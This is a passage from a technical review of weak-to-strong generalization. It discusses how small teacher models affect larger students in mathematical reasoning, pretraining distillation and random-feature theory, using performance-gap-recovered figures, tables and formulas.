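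Using other Qwen2.5 models, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* that copying a weak teacher can also work. They measured recovery with the PGR formula, again using reinforcement learning on the student as the ceiling. A 7B student specialized in mathematics scored 60.2% on MATH before training. Its score fell to 52.0% after it copied all the solutions of a 0.5B teacher that scored 32.2%, but rose to 69.2% when it copied only the solutions with correct answers. Much of the harm therefore came from the wrong solutions, although filtering them out requires an answer key.

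Wrong solutions sometimes helped, though. With a 1.5B teacher that scored 59.0%, the same student reached 79.0% when trained only on correct solutions and 70.2% when trained only on incorrect ones, which was 10 points above its starting score. These students had not been trained to reason at length, and they could learn the form of a worked solution even from a failed one.

Yuan and colleagues also used the 1.5B teacher with larger students. Averaged over five tests, recovery was 47% for a 14B student and 50% for a 32B student when they copied every solution, and 71% and 69% when they copied only correct ones. The curve is flat, like the one after the cold start, but it covers only two student sizes.

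### Cases where on-policy distillation fails

A student that writes its own solutions can still lose its lead over the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7B student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. Their teacher, a 1.5B model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 51.3%. On-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%. The size of the lead cannot explain this result, because the 14B student in the Qwen2.5 sweep improved despite being 33 points ahead of its teacher, while this one was only 5 points ahead. A more likely reason is that the 7B student had already learned to reason from the solutions of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and had less to gain from imitating its teacher.

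In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an 8B student initially averaged 17.0% on four sets of competition problems, while its 4B teacher averaged 48.8% after reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation raised the student to 46.5%, a gain of almost 30 points, but its PGR is negative because it still scored below the teacher. Copying raised it to 45.7%. The small difference between the two methods agrees with Bao and colleagues' finding that the choice between them matters little when teacher and student are close in size.

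Both groups propose similar remedies. Feng and colleagues replace the reward with the teacher's log-probability for each token after reinforcement learning minus its log-probability before. A token earns a positive reward if reinforcement learning made the teacher more likely to produce it, even if the teacher still assigns it a lower probability than the student does. This is meant to pass on what the teacher learned without its general limitations. A penalty keeps the student close to its original behavior. With this reward, the 7B student's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%.

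Bao and colleagues used the same kind of reward in their own sweep. Under the 0.5B teacher, peak scores were 65.3% at 3B, 75.0% at 7B and 79.9% at 14B, about 2 to 4 points higher than before. The corresponding PGRs were 75%, 85% and 84%. The curve's shape hardly changed, as expected if the shape comes mainly from the starting scores.

### A formula for the peak score

Bao and colleagues fitted a formula to the peak scores of all 25 combinations of teacher and student, together with five runs whose teachers had themselves learned by distillation. Let N_S and N_T be the sizes of student and teacher in billions of parameters, and let G_T be the teacher's accuracy as a fraction. When the teacher is no larger than the student, the fitted share of problems that the student still gets wrong at its peak is

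1 − G_peak = 0.97 · N_S^(−0.30) · N_T^(0.27) · (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

When the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the size and accuracy of an expert the same size as the student, because larger teachers helped little more and sometimes did harm.

In a student-size sweep, only the student's size, N_S, changes. With the 0.5B teacher's figures, the predicted error is about 0.50 · N_S^(−0.30), so doubling the student's size cuts the error by about 19%. The formula gives peak scores of about 56%, 64%, 72% and 78% for the four larger students. These are 3 points too high at 1.5B and 3B and almost exact at the two largest sizes.

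The ceiling model's error falls proportionally faster than the student's. From 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, it drops from 36.4% to about 13%, while the student's drops from 47.0% to 22.3%. The student goes from making 1.3 times as many errors as its ceiling model to 1.8 times as many. PGR still rises because it depends on differences in accuracy, not ratios of errors. If the formula held for ever larger students, their errors would shrink towards zero and PGR would approach 100%, even as the ratio of their errors to their ceiling models' errors kept growing. Bao and colleagues looked for a floor on the student's error and found no sign of one, but they tested students only up to 14 billion parameters.

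When refitted without the 14B students, the formula predicted their peaks with a typical error of 0.55 points. This is a good result for one further doubling in size, but it provides little evidence about a student a thousand times larger than its teacher. The same method applied to starting scores missed the 14B value by 4 points. The data also come from one model family and one subject, with a single training run for each combination and solutions of at most about 2,000 tokens. With 6,300 test problems, chance gives each score a standard error of about half a point, and differences between repeated training runs would add to that.

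The restriction to one family may be the most serious of these limits. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards that need no answer key. Llama models learned substantially under these conditions only after finetuning on written-out reasoning, and they did best with further pretraining as well. This is a different kind of weak supervision, but the finding suggests that a sweep with Llama students might give quite different results.

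The formula's exponent on N_T implies that, of two teachers with the same accuracy, the smaller one produces a better student. Bao and colleagues checked this with a 3B teacher taken from an early stage of its reinforcement learning, when it scored 66.0%. A 7B student reached 73.8% under this teacher and 77.5% under the fully trained 1.5B expert, although that expert scored only 63.6%. More of the early 3B model's score probably came from pretraining, where the 7B student was already ahead, and less from reinforcement learning, which the student lacked.

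Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for simple linear students. A supervisor's value depends on the part of its error that remains after the student has learned from it, because a student cannot reproduce errors it cannot represent. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The proof does not cover language models trained by on-policy distillation, but the argument applies to any student-size sweep. Even a fixed supervisor's value can still change across the sweep, since students of different sizes may learn different parts of its error.

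### Bootstrapping brings no gain

In chess, bootstrapping through models of intermediate size helped large students. Bao and colleagues tried this in mathematics. They trained only the 0.5B model with reinforcement learning, then used each student, at its peak performance, to teach the next, larger model in the chain. Some chains included every size, while others skipped one or more.

| Final student | Taught directly by the 0.5B expert | Taught through a chain |
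|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0% to 71.3% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Every chain did slightly worse than direct teaching, and longer chains tended to do worse than shorter ones. The same was true of three chains that used the reward based on changes in the teacher. Chance could produce differences of about a point in single runs, and the chains are not independent tests because they share some stages. These results are therefore stronger evidence that bootstrapping does not help than that it does harm.

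The 1.5B intermediate teacher in the chain scored 53.0%, 13 points more than the 0.5B expert that had taught it, but the 3B student learned slightly less from it than from the expert. Bao and colleagues cite a possible explanation from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026). In its mathematical model, a network has room for a limited number of features and keeps the most useful ones. A feature's usefulness depends on how often its task comes up and how much the feature contributes to solving it, so smaller networks lose what is rare or complicated. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger ones learned rare and complex tasks. In a chain, each stage would therefore pass on only some of the features that the original expert acquired through reinforcement learning.

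Bao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it fits the experiment imperfectly. Each model in the chain is larger than the one before, so it should have more room for features, and the losses would have to occur in the transfer. Li and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why a teacher's score can mislead, which is that a better teacher helps only if it can do something the student has not already learned. The 1.5B model outscored the 0.5B expert largely because of its better pretraining, and the 3B student's pretraining was better still. The student lacked the effect of reinforcement learning, which the chain could deliver only indirectly.

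## Language-model pretraining with a small teacher

The students described so far had all finished pretraining before weak supervision began, and in mathematics their starting scores accounted for the whole rise in PGR. When a small teacher helps with pretraining, the student starts from random weights, so it has no useful starting score. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained students of four sizes this way. With a fixed teacher, the benefit on text like the training data shrank as the student grew and then turned negative, but the larger students still benefited on other kinds of text.

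### Learning from real text and a teacher at once

In ordinary pretraining, a model reads real text and learns to predict each next token. Here, unlike in on-policy distillation, an already trained teacher reads the same real text. It gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns from both sources. If x is the token that actually comes next, p the student's probabilities and q the teacher's, the loss is

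L = (1 − α) · (−log p(x)) + α · KL(q‖p)

where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)), summed over all tokens v. The weight α sets how much the teacher counts. At 0 the student trains on real text alone, and at 1 it trains only on the teacher's predictions.

Suppose the text reads "The soup was cold", and the teacher gives "cold" a probability of 0.1 and "hot" 0.3. Ordinary training pushes the student towards a probability of 1 for "cold" and 0 for everything else. With α at 0.2, the target for "cold" is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the target for "hot" is 0.06.

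The example also shows how a weak teacher might help. Real text contains only one of the many words that could have come next, so it is a noisy guide to their probabilities. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trade-off in which the teacher's probabilities reduce this noise but add bias wherever the teacher is wrong. The student gains on easy passages, where a small teacher is roughly right, but on hard ones the teacher is wrong and the bias can outweigh the benefit.

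A student finetuned on weak labels can draw on knowledge from pretraining, but here the student learns everything from the text or the teacher. Unless α is 1, the student also trains on the true next token, so it can learn to predict tokens the teacher gets wrong.

### One teacher, four student sizes

Lu and Liu used models with 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, built on the Llama 3 design. For the size grid, they trained every teacher and student on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. They tried six values of α from 0.2 to 1 for each pair and reported the best one for each test.

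They tested the students on unseen text from the same source as the training data, on 11 other collections (including news, law, mathematics and computer code), and on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. For the same-source text and the 11 other collections, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

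The table shows each student's percentage improvement over a model of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher. Each row covers one teacher, with students in increasing order of size, starting at the teacher's own size.

| Test | Teacher | 0.7B student | 1.7B student | 3.8B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | 0.7B | +0.1% | −0.3% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
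| Text like the training data | 1.7B | – | +1.0% | −0.3% | −1.9% |
| Text like the training data | 3.8B | – | – | +1.2% | −0.6% |
| Other text | 0.7B | +0.5% | +1.6% | +0.3% | +1.4% |
| Other text | 1.7B | – | +3.5% | +2.7% | +3.4% |
| Other text | 3.8B | – | – | +4.7% | +4.8% |
| Benchmarks | 0.7B | +1.3% | +0.7% | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| Benchmarks | 1.7B | – | +1.5% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Benchmarks | 3.8B | – | – | +2.8% | +1.8% |

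On text like the training data, the figures in every row fall as the student grows, and the 8B student does worse with any smaller teacher than with none. On other text, the 8B student improves with every teacher, and there is no clear trend with student size. On the benchmarks, it improves with two of the three smaller teachers and loses 0.3% with the smallest. Testing only on text like the training data would therefore suggest that a fixed teacher becomes harmful as students grow, while testing only on other text would suggest that student size hardly matters.

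These percentages are not PGRs, because they compare the student with a model trained on real text alone, which corresponds to the ceiling, and leave out the teacher's own score. With the 0.7B teacher, the perplexities on familiar text give a PGR of about 99% for the 1.7B student, 96% for the 3.8B and 95% for the 8B. A student that ignored its teacher entirely would score 100% here, so these high PGRs are not the strong results they would be in a weak-to-strong experiment.

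The negative figures also depend on the range of α tested. The gain is zero by definition at α = 0, so a loss of 3.2% shows only that values of 0.2 or more were too high for that student. In 17 of the 18 results for students larger than their teachers, the best α was 0.2, the lowest value tried. A smaller value might have removed the losses on familiar text and increased some of the gains elsewhere.

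The effects are modest. For the 8B student, the 3.2% loss is about 0.3 points of perplexity, while increasing an 8B model's ordinary training from 30 to 50 billion tokens lowers perplexity by about 1 point. Many of the benchmark gains are too small to interpret. Lu and Liu trained two 3.8B models without a teacher on 50 billion tokens each, one as a teacher and one as a baseline, and their average benchmark accuracies were 42.9% and 42.2%. That is a relative difference of about 1.7%, more than the 3.8B student gained from either smaller teacher. Picking the best of six weights for each test also favors lucky runs. The decline on familiar text is more convincing because it occurs at every step under all three teachers.

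With longer training, the student's performance relative to the baseline still differed between tests. When the 0.7B teacher, the 1.7B student and the baseline all trained on 300 billion tokens, with α fixed at 0.2, the student was 0.8% worse than the baseline on familiar text, 2.4% better on other text and 0.3% better on the benchmarks.

### Why the tests disagree

The average for other text combines widely varying results from different collections. When the 0.7B teacher helped train the 1.7B student, two collections of code and one of mathematics accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement. On one of the code collections, the student's perplexity fell from 20.8 to 19.4, even though the teacher's was 30.6. On news articles and on questions in several languages, the student did slightly worse than it did without a teacher.

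Lu and Liu also examined individual tokens, using students with 1.7 billion parameters. They checked whether the teacher and the ordinary student each ranked the correct token among their ten most likely. On the 2% to 5% of tokens where only the teacher did, distillation lowered perplexity by 30% to 40%. On the 2% to 4% where only the ordinary student did, distillation raised perplexity by 55% to 65%. As a student grows relative to its teacher, the first group should shrink and the second should grow, which would explain the decline on familiar text, but Lu and Liu did not repeat the analysis at other student sizes. Both effects are probably exaggerated, because a second ordinary student would also tend to do better where the first had failed and worse where it had succeeded.

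It is less clear why the gains on other text survive. Lu and Liu suggest that distillation transfers knowledge that helps a model generalize. On code, at least, the teacher was much worse than the student, so its knowledge of code is unlikely to be the main cause. The teacher's softer targets may also stop the student from fitting the training text too narrowly. Lu and Liu argue against a simple version of this idea, in which the benefit comes from spreading a little probability over all tokens. That should help most where the ordinary student is already confident, but they found the largest gains where that student was least certain. The benefit could still come from spreading probability over plausible tokens only, as a teacher does.

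### Learning from the teacher alone

When α is 1, the student never trains on the true next token, as in finetuning on weak labels. In Lu and Liu's runs, the 1.7B student reached a perplexity of about 14.8 on familiar text, compared with 14.9 for its 0.7B teacher and 12.2 for the ordinary student. PGR was therefore about 3%.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and 8 billion to 512 billion tokens of teacher-labeled text. They found that a student larger than its teacher can reach a lower loss than the teacher, but only when the amount of text is limited. As the amount grows, the student starts out behind the teacher and overtakes it, but then its loss rises again until it equals the teacher's.

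The student returns to the teacher's level because, with unlimited weak labels, a student larger than its teacher has the capacity to imitate it perfectly and is expected to do so. Busbridge and colleagues note that this does not explain why the student outperforms the teacher before then.

They also fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. Write L_T for the teacher's loss, N for the student's parameter count and D for the number of tokens it trains on. With rounded exponents, the student's loss is

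L_S = L_T + g · (A / N^0.32 + B / D^0.64)^0.76

where A and B are positive constants and g is a positive factor that depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss that the student would reach by ordinary training. The second term shrinks as the student grows. In a student-size sweep, the predicted loss therefore levels off at the teacher's loss, while the loss from ordinary training keeps falling. PGR would stay near zero for students much larger than their teacher, much as it did under the smallest chess supervisors.

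However, the second term is always positive, so the formula can never predict that a student will beat its teacher, although Busbridge and colleagues observed this. They report that the formula fits with an error of about 1% or less, which suggests that students beat their teachers by only small margins. The formula is useful for estimating the limit that large students approach, but not how far they can surpass their teacher.

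Beating ordinary training is harder than beating the teacher. Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student had a modest amount of data or compute. With enough of either, ordinary training always matched or beat distillation, and even the best possible teacher could produce only a tie as data grew without limit. Larger students also needed better teachers to beat ordinary training. In one set of runs, a student with 198 million parameters did so under every teacher, while a student with 1.82 billion did so only under teachers trained with the largest compute budget.

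The amount of teacher-labeled text could therefore change the result of a size sweep. If larger students learn to imitate the teacher from fewer tokens, the same amount of text might leave a small student at its peak performance and a large one already declining toward the teacher's level. Repeating the sweep with several amounts of text would show whether this had happened.

### Using the teacher only at the start

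Rawat and colleagues tested whether removing a small teacher partway through training keeps its early benefit without holding the student back later. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter student on 545 billion tokens with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, placing two-thirds of the weight on the teacher. After 36,000 of the 208,000 training steps, the student predicted the next token correctly 57.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% under ordinary training. With the teacher kept to the end, the student finished at 58.5%, below the 59.0% from ordinary training. Removing the teacher at step 36,000 raised the student's final accuracy to 59.1%.

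*Late-to-Early Training* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two schedules on students with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, using much less data. Keeping a much smaller teacher throughout training lowered average accuracy on nine tasks by 0.2 points for the 1.4B student and 1.1 points for the 7B student. Using the teacher only early in training raised average accuracy by 1.3 and 1.4 points, respectively.

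*Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on DeepMind's Gopher models, describes attempts to speed up pretraining with a smaller teacher. The teacher accelerated early training but brought only small gains over a full run, and the period when it helped got shorter as students grew. This may partly explain the decline in Lu and Liu's grid, where the teacher's weight stayed constant throughout training. A larger student probably overtakes its teacher sooner and then spends more of its training learning from predictions worse than its own.

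### The same student under different measures

Rawat and colleagues published scores for the teacher, the student and ordinary training, so PGR can be calculated on several measures for a single student. This student learned from its teacher until the end of training. Because it also trained on real text, its PGRs can be compared with one another but not with those from finetuning on weak labels alone.

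| Measure | Teacher | Student | Ordinary training | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | 57.70% | 58.46% | 58.99% | 59% |
| Average score on 28 tasks | 42.56 | 44.39 | 47.32 | 38% |
| Log-perplexity (lower is better) | 1.951 | 2.071 | 1.868 | −145% |

The student beats its teacher on the first two measures and does worse on the third. PGR also varies across the 28 tasks, with 70% on reading comprehension and 13% on commonsense reasoning.

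Part of the difference between accuracy and log-perplexity probably comes from the training recipe. Rawat and colleagues rescaled the teacher's probabilities before training the student on them, which changes how confident the targets are but not which token ranks first. A student that learns the altered confidence can still choose the right token, so its accuracy need not drop, but poorly calibrated confidence worsens its log-perplexity. If larger students copied that confidence more closely, PGR could fall on log-perplexity while rising on accuracy as the student grows.

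## Random-feature models: the effect of student size calculated

Researchers can calculate a PGR curve for random-feature models before running an experiment, because the models' size is a single number and their errors follow from equations. Language models are too complicated for this. The calculations show that as a student grows, its accuracy can rise, level off or fall back to its teacher's, depending on what limits its training.

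### A network whose size is a single number

A random-feature model is a network with two layers. The first turns an input x into m numbers, its features, using random weights uᵢ that training never changes. The second multiplies each feature by a trainable weight aᵢ and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(uᵢ · x)

Here σ is a fixed function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training can only combine features the network already has, so a wider network, which has more features, can express more functions.

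*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to study whether a student needs sophisticated abilities to beat its supervisor. The teacher learns from unlimited correct data, so its errors come only from having few features. The student has infinitely many features and learns only from the teacher's outputs, though the results also hold for finite students with enough features. Error is the average squared distance from the correct value, scaled so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1.

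### Why stopping early helps

The student is wide enough to copy its teacher exactly, and with enough training it does. It can beat the teacher only if training stops first. Any function is a sum of components, much as a sound is a sum of frequencies, and the student learns some components faster than others. After training for a time t, it has picked up a fraction

1 − e^(−λt)

of each component in the teacher's output, where λ is the speed at which it learns that component.

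Suppose the correct function contains only fast components. A narrow teacher cannot express it exactly, and its best approximation includes slow components that the correct function lacks. If λ is 1 for a fast component and 0.01 for a slow one, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99.3% of the first and 4.9% of the second. Error depends on the square of the fraction learned, so the slow component adds only 0.24% as much error for the student as for the teacher. By t = 1,000 the student has learned almost all of both components and no longer has an advantage over the teacher.

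Early stopping works only if the correct function consists mostly of what the student learns fastest. If the student learned part of it slowly, stopping early would leave that part out along with the teacher's mistakes.

### How far the student can get ahead

Write L_T for the teacher's error and L_S for the student's. Medvedev and colleagues prove two results about how small L_S can be with a well-chosen stopping time, both leaving out constant and logarithmic factors:

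- **ReLU features.** L_S is at most about L_T^1.49. The inputs must be spread evenly over a sphere in more than 200 dimensions, the correct function must be a polynomial with only even powers, and the teacher must be fairly wide. The proof also assumes that the features affect the error as Gaussian random numbers would.
- **Linear features (σ changes nothing).** L_S is at most about L_T². Here a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot must carry the whole signal, with many weaker directions carrying none.

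Their simulations gave slightly better exponents, about 1.85 for ReLU and 2.03 for linear features.

They also prove that L_S is at least ¾ · L_T² for any features, student width or stopping time. A student can therefore be far better than its teacher only if the teacher is already good.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that ReLU students can reach the square of the teacher's error when the correct function has a single level of complexity. When the function mixes levels, the gain can be smaller. In one of their examples, the student takes so long to learn a small, complex component that it meanwhile copies the teacher's errors on the main one, and the best exponent drops from 2 to 5/3. In another, the teacher is too narrow to learn the complex component, and the student improves on the teacher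 by at most a constant factor. They conclude that the student cannot recover what the teacher could not represent.

That conclusion need not hold when the student can learn new features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a linear teacher that can only guess on examples containing only a "hard" signal. Its student, a network with a trainable first layer, can still reach almost zero error. Many training examples contain both an easy and a hard signal, so the teacher labels them correctly using the easy one, and the student learns the hard one from them. With plentiful data, this gain also appeared early in training but disappeared when training went on too long.

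### PGR when the teacher's error is 0.1

Suppose the teacher's error is 0.1 and a student trained by that teacher can at best reach the square of that error, 0.01. Using errors instead of scores, PGR is (w − s) / (w − c), where w is the teacher's error, s is the student's error and c is the ceiling error. The ceiling is now a true limit, because it is the lowest error a student of that width can reach with any choice of weights. As the student widens, the ceiling error shrinks towards zero.

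| Ceiling error c | Lowest possible student error s | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 90.9% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 90% |

Once the ceiling error drops below 0.01, the student's error cannot fall any further but the ceiling error can, so the highest possible PGR falls and levels off at 90%. In general, the limit for a very wide student is 1 − L_T, which is 50% for a teacher with an error of 0.5 and 10% for one with an error of 0.9. Medvedev and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit, which allows a student error of 0.0092 in this example, for a PGR of 91%.

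Bootstrapping loosens the limit but does not remove it. If the first teacher has an error of 0.1, the proven lower limit on error for any chain of students is 0.0026, which would allow a PGR of 97%. The theorem does not establish whether a chain can get close to this limit.

### Noisy teachers and narrow teachers

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, give the teacher a limited number of noisy labels, as in a real experiment. Both models train with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, instead of early stopping. The teacher's error then consists of variance, which comes from noise in its labels, and bias, which would remain without noise because the teacher has too few features, too few examples or too strong a penalty.

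Wu and colleagues find that the student's error can shrink faster than the teacher's as the teacher gets more data, but not if the teacher's width and penalty are already ideal. When variance dominates, some choice of student width and penalty always achieves this faster rate, even if the teacher's error does not shrink at all.

A simplified calculation shows what this means for student size. Suppose that a model effectively fits K components of the correct function, that the components it leaves out add 1/K² to its error, and that noise adds K/n, where n is the teacher's number of labels. With a million labels and too weak a penalty, the teacher fits 10,000 components and has an error of 0.01, almost all of it noise. A student that fits fewer components inherits less of the noise:

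| Components the student fits | Error from missing components | Error from inherited noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.00002 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The student's width, its penalty and its number of teacher-labeled examples each limit K, and the lowest limit sets its value. With unlimited teacher labels, the penalty has no effect and only width limits K. Widening the student from 100 to 10,000 features then lowers PGR from 99% to zero, and only students narrower than the teacher beat it. If a penalty instead holds K at 100, students with a thousand or a million features both have an error of about 0.0002, and PGR stays near 98%. With the same teacher and task, PGR can therefore fall steeply or stay flat as the student grows, depending on what limits K.

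When bias dominates, the student can improve the rate only under stricter conditions. It must be wider than the teacher, and the correct function must lie mostly in the leading components. The teacher's width and penalty and the student's number of labels must also fall within certain ranges. With unlimited teacher labels, these conditions cannot all hold.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result, since the teacher in Medvedev and colleagues' model makes only bias errors and the student has unlimited labels. The results differ because early stopping restrains the student however many labels it has, while a ridge penalty loses its effect as labels accumulate. Wu and colleagues note that their analysis does not directly cover early stopping.

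A teacher whose error is mostly variance resembles a small language model that could do a task well but learned it from few or noisy examples, which may describe many supervisors in text classification. A teacher whose error is mostly bias resembles a small model that lacks the capacity for the task, as a fully trained chess supervisor might. The briefly trained Qwen3 chess supervisor would be closer to the high-variance teacher, which fits its students' high recovery. This is only an analogy, because the theory concerns squared error in regression, and Wu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error in language models.

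### Student width and the number of labels

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* removes early stopping and the penalty, so only the student's width and its number of teacher-labeled examples can keep it from copying the teacher. The smaller of the two is the bottleneck, which determines how many directions the student can fit and therefore how much of the teacher's error it filters out. Increasing the larger one only makes the fit more precise.

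One of the paper's simulations uses inputs with 400 dimensions, of which 20 carry the signal, and a teacher with 16 features. The student trains on 200 labels. Applied to this case, the formulas for very large networks predict that the student beats the teacher if it has between 26 and 94 features, does worse between 95 and 430, and beats it again above 430. The student does worst near 200 features, where the number of features equals the number of labels and the fit becomes unstable. The simulated curve follows the predictions closely except near that point.

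The same formulas give a different curve for 1,000 labels. Students with about 25 to 399 features beat the teacher. Above 400, both features and labels outnumber the input dimensions, so the student reproduces the teacher exactly and PGR is zero, even though the widest students do gain with 200 labels. Varying student size with only one number of labels could therefore suggest either that large students do well or that they merely copy the teacher.

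It is hard to tell which of these regimes applies to a finetuned language model. The model has far more parameters than there are weak labels, which would make labels the bottleneck and extra size helpful. But finetuning may effectively change a pretrained model in only a small number of directions, so its parameter count may be a poor measure of its width in the random-feature sense.

### Adding pretrained knowledge

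*Discrepancies are Virtue* builds on this idea of a small number of directions. It treats finetuning as regression on features that pretraining has already supplied. Let the teacher's features span d_T directions and the student's d_S, with an overlap of d_O. If the teacher trains on n noisy labels and the student on N weak ones, the teacher's variance is proportional to d_T / n, and the student's to

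d_O / n + (d_S / N) · (d_T − d_O) / n

The student inherits the teacher's noise in full where their features overlap. Elsewhere the noise is effectively random for the student and largely averages out. In the paper's example, a student might recognize a car's brand by its logo, while the teacher uses the shape of the body. The teacher's mistakes about body shapes would be mostly unrelated to logos.

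This can make recovery rise with size. Suppose the teacher uses 100 directions and the student gets 1,000 weak labels. A student that uses 50 directions, 40 of them shared with the teacher, keeps 43% of the teacher's variance. If a larger student uses only 20 directions, 10 of them shared, it keeps 12%. The paper cites earlier measurements on language tasks in which stronger pretrained models needed fewer directions. How the overlap changes with size is a separate question, and in this formula the overlap matters more than the number of directions the student uses.

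Pretraining can also determine whether the student learns at all. Yao and colleagues analyse a task in which the student must find one direction in a very high-dimensional space, and the output gives no linear or quadratic signal of that direction. A student that starts from a random direction fails even with correct labels, so its ceiling is worse than the weak supervisor and PGR is not meaningful. If pretraining places the student close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels moves it closer until the supervisor's bias stops its progress. The proof guarantees this only when the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the target, depending on the function, but in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees.

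Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less exact prior knowledge. Their student is a reward model. Pretraining has narrowed its search to a subspace of s dimensions but has not found the target direction within it. They prove that the student can find this direction with about s^1.5 weakly labeled examples, regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. For s = 128, that is about 1,450 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving s would cut the number by almost two-thirds, so larger models would need fewer labels if their subspaces were narrower, but the theory does not connect s to model size.

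In the simulation, with 1,024 input dimensions, many of the weakly supervised student's relevant neurons aligned closely with the right direction within 10,000 training steps. Ordinary finetuning on correct labels had not finished after 20 million steps, and it overwrote features that the student used for another task. The comparison gives weak supervision an advantage, though, because the weakly supervised student also generated its own inputs, almost all from the useful subspace, and trained on a transformed version of the teacher's output. The theorem covers only how well the student's features align with the right direction, and the accuracy of that alignment has a limit that depends partly on the weak model's errors. It therefore does not show that the student beats its teacher on the task.

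### Which observed trends the models reproduce

The random-feature models reproduce several patterns from the language-model experiments. Students improve and then decline as they train on weak labels, as they did in reward modeling and mathematics. Very large amounts of teacher-labeled data bring a student back to its teacher's level, as Busbridge and colleagues found in pretraining. Better teachers allow higher recovery, as on text and chess. A wide student's accuracy can also level off while its ceiling keeps rising, the main pattern in the 2023 chess results. The models can also produce a low, flat curve like the one for reward modeling, but the square limit forces PGR as low as 10% only when the teacher is barely better than a model that always answers zero.

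The rise on text classification is harder to reproduce. In the models without pretraining, widening the student makes it more flexible but gives it no more information. For recovery to rise steadily, the calculation has to assume that larger students start with better features, as in the example based on *Discrepancies are Virtue*. That may well be true of language models, but the calculation doesn't show it.

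The calculations also leave out starting scores. Medvedev and colleagues' student begins by answering zero to every input, so everything it achieves comes from training on the teacher's outputs. The calculations can therefore describe only the part of PGR added by training, not the part due to starting scores, which drove the rise in mathematics. They also cannot reproduce the chess students that ended below their starting scores, because a student that starts with no knowledge cannot lose any. Awano and Suzuki do allow for forgetting, but their guarantee covers the student's other abilities, whereas the chess students got worse at the task they were training on.

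## Which task properties go with rising, falling or flat recovery

In the random-feature models, PGR can rise, fall or stay flat as the student grows, depending on what limits the student's training. The language-model experiments are harder to interpret because the task and the training setup changed together. The table compares the main student-size sweeps, with the random-feature calculations in the last row. It leaves out experiments with only one student size, such as EleutherAI's.

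| Case | Answer | Weak labels | Training length | Stopping rule | Starting score | Ceiling as student grows | PGR as student grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification (2023) | Yes or no | Supervisor's probabilities | Up to 2 passes | Accuracy on held-out weak labels | Low at most sizes, much higher at the largest | Rises in the median, falls on some datasets | Rises |
| Chess puzzles (2023) | One move | Supervisor's top move | 5 passes | None | Rises with size | Rises | Falls |
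| Reward modeling (2023) | Better of two replies | Supervisor's probabilities | 1 pass | None | Not reported | Rises | Flat, near 10% |
| Mathematics (2026) | Worked solution | Teacher's probabilities for the student's own tokens | Up to 10 passes | Best test score | Rises from 39% to 73% | Rises | Rises, then levels off |
| Pretraining (2026) | Next token | True token plus teacher's probabilities | 50 billion tokens | None | None (random weights) | Rises | Falls slightly on familiar text |
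| Random features (theory) | A number | Teacher's output | Varies | Best moment, or a penalty on large weights | None | Rises | Any direction |

OpenAI used one family of models for all three tasks, so model family cannot explain why the three curves differ, but almost anything else could. Text classification and chess differ in every column. Text classification and reward modeling are more alike, since both have two possible answers and soft labels, but they differ in training length, stopping rule and the source of the correct labels. Three tasks allow only two independent comparisons, too few to separate this many differences. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between text and reward modeling as an open question, along with what makes a concept easy or hard to elicit.

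Experiments that change one property and keep the task and models the same provide better evidence. Most show whether the property affects how much a student recovers, but few show whether it affects the direction of the curve. A change that lowers PGR equally at every student size leaves the direction the same. The ranking below gives most weight to evidence about direction.

| Rank | Explanation | Effect on how much students recover | Effect on the curve's direction |
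|---|---|---|---|
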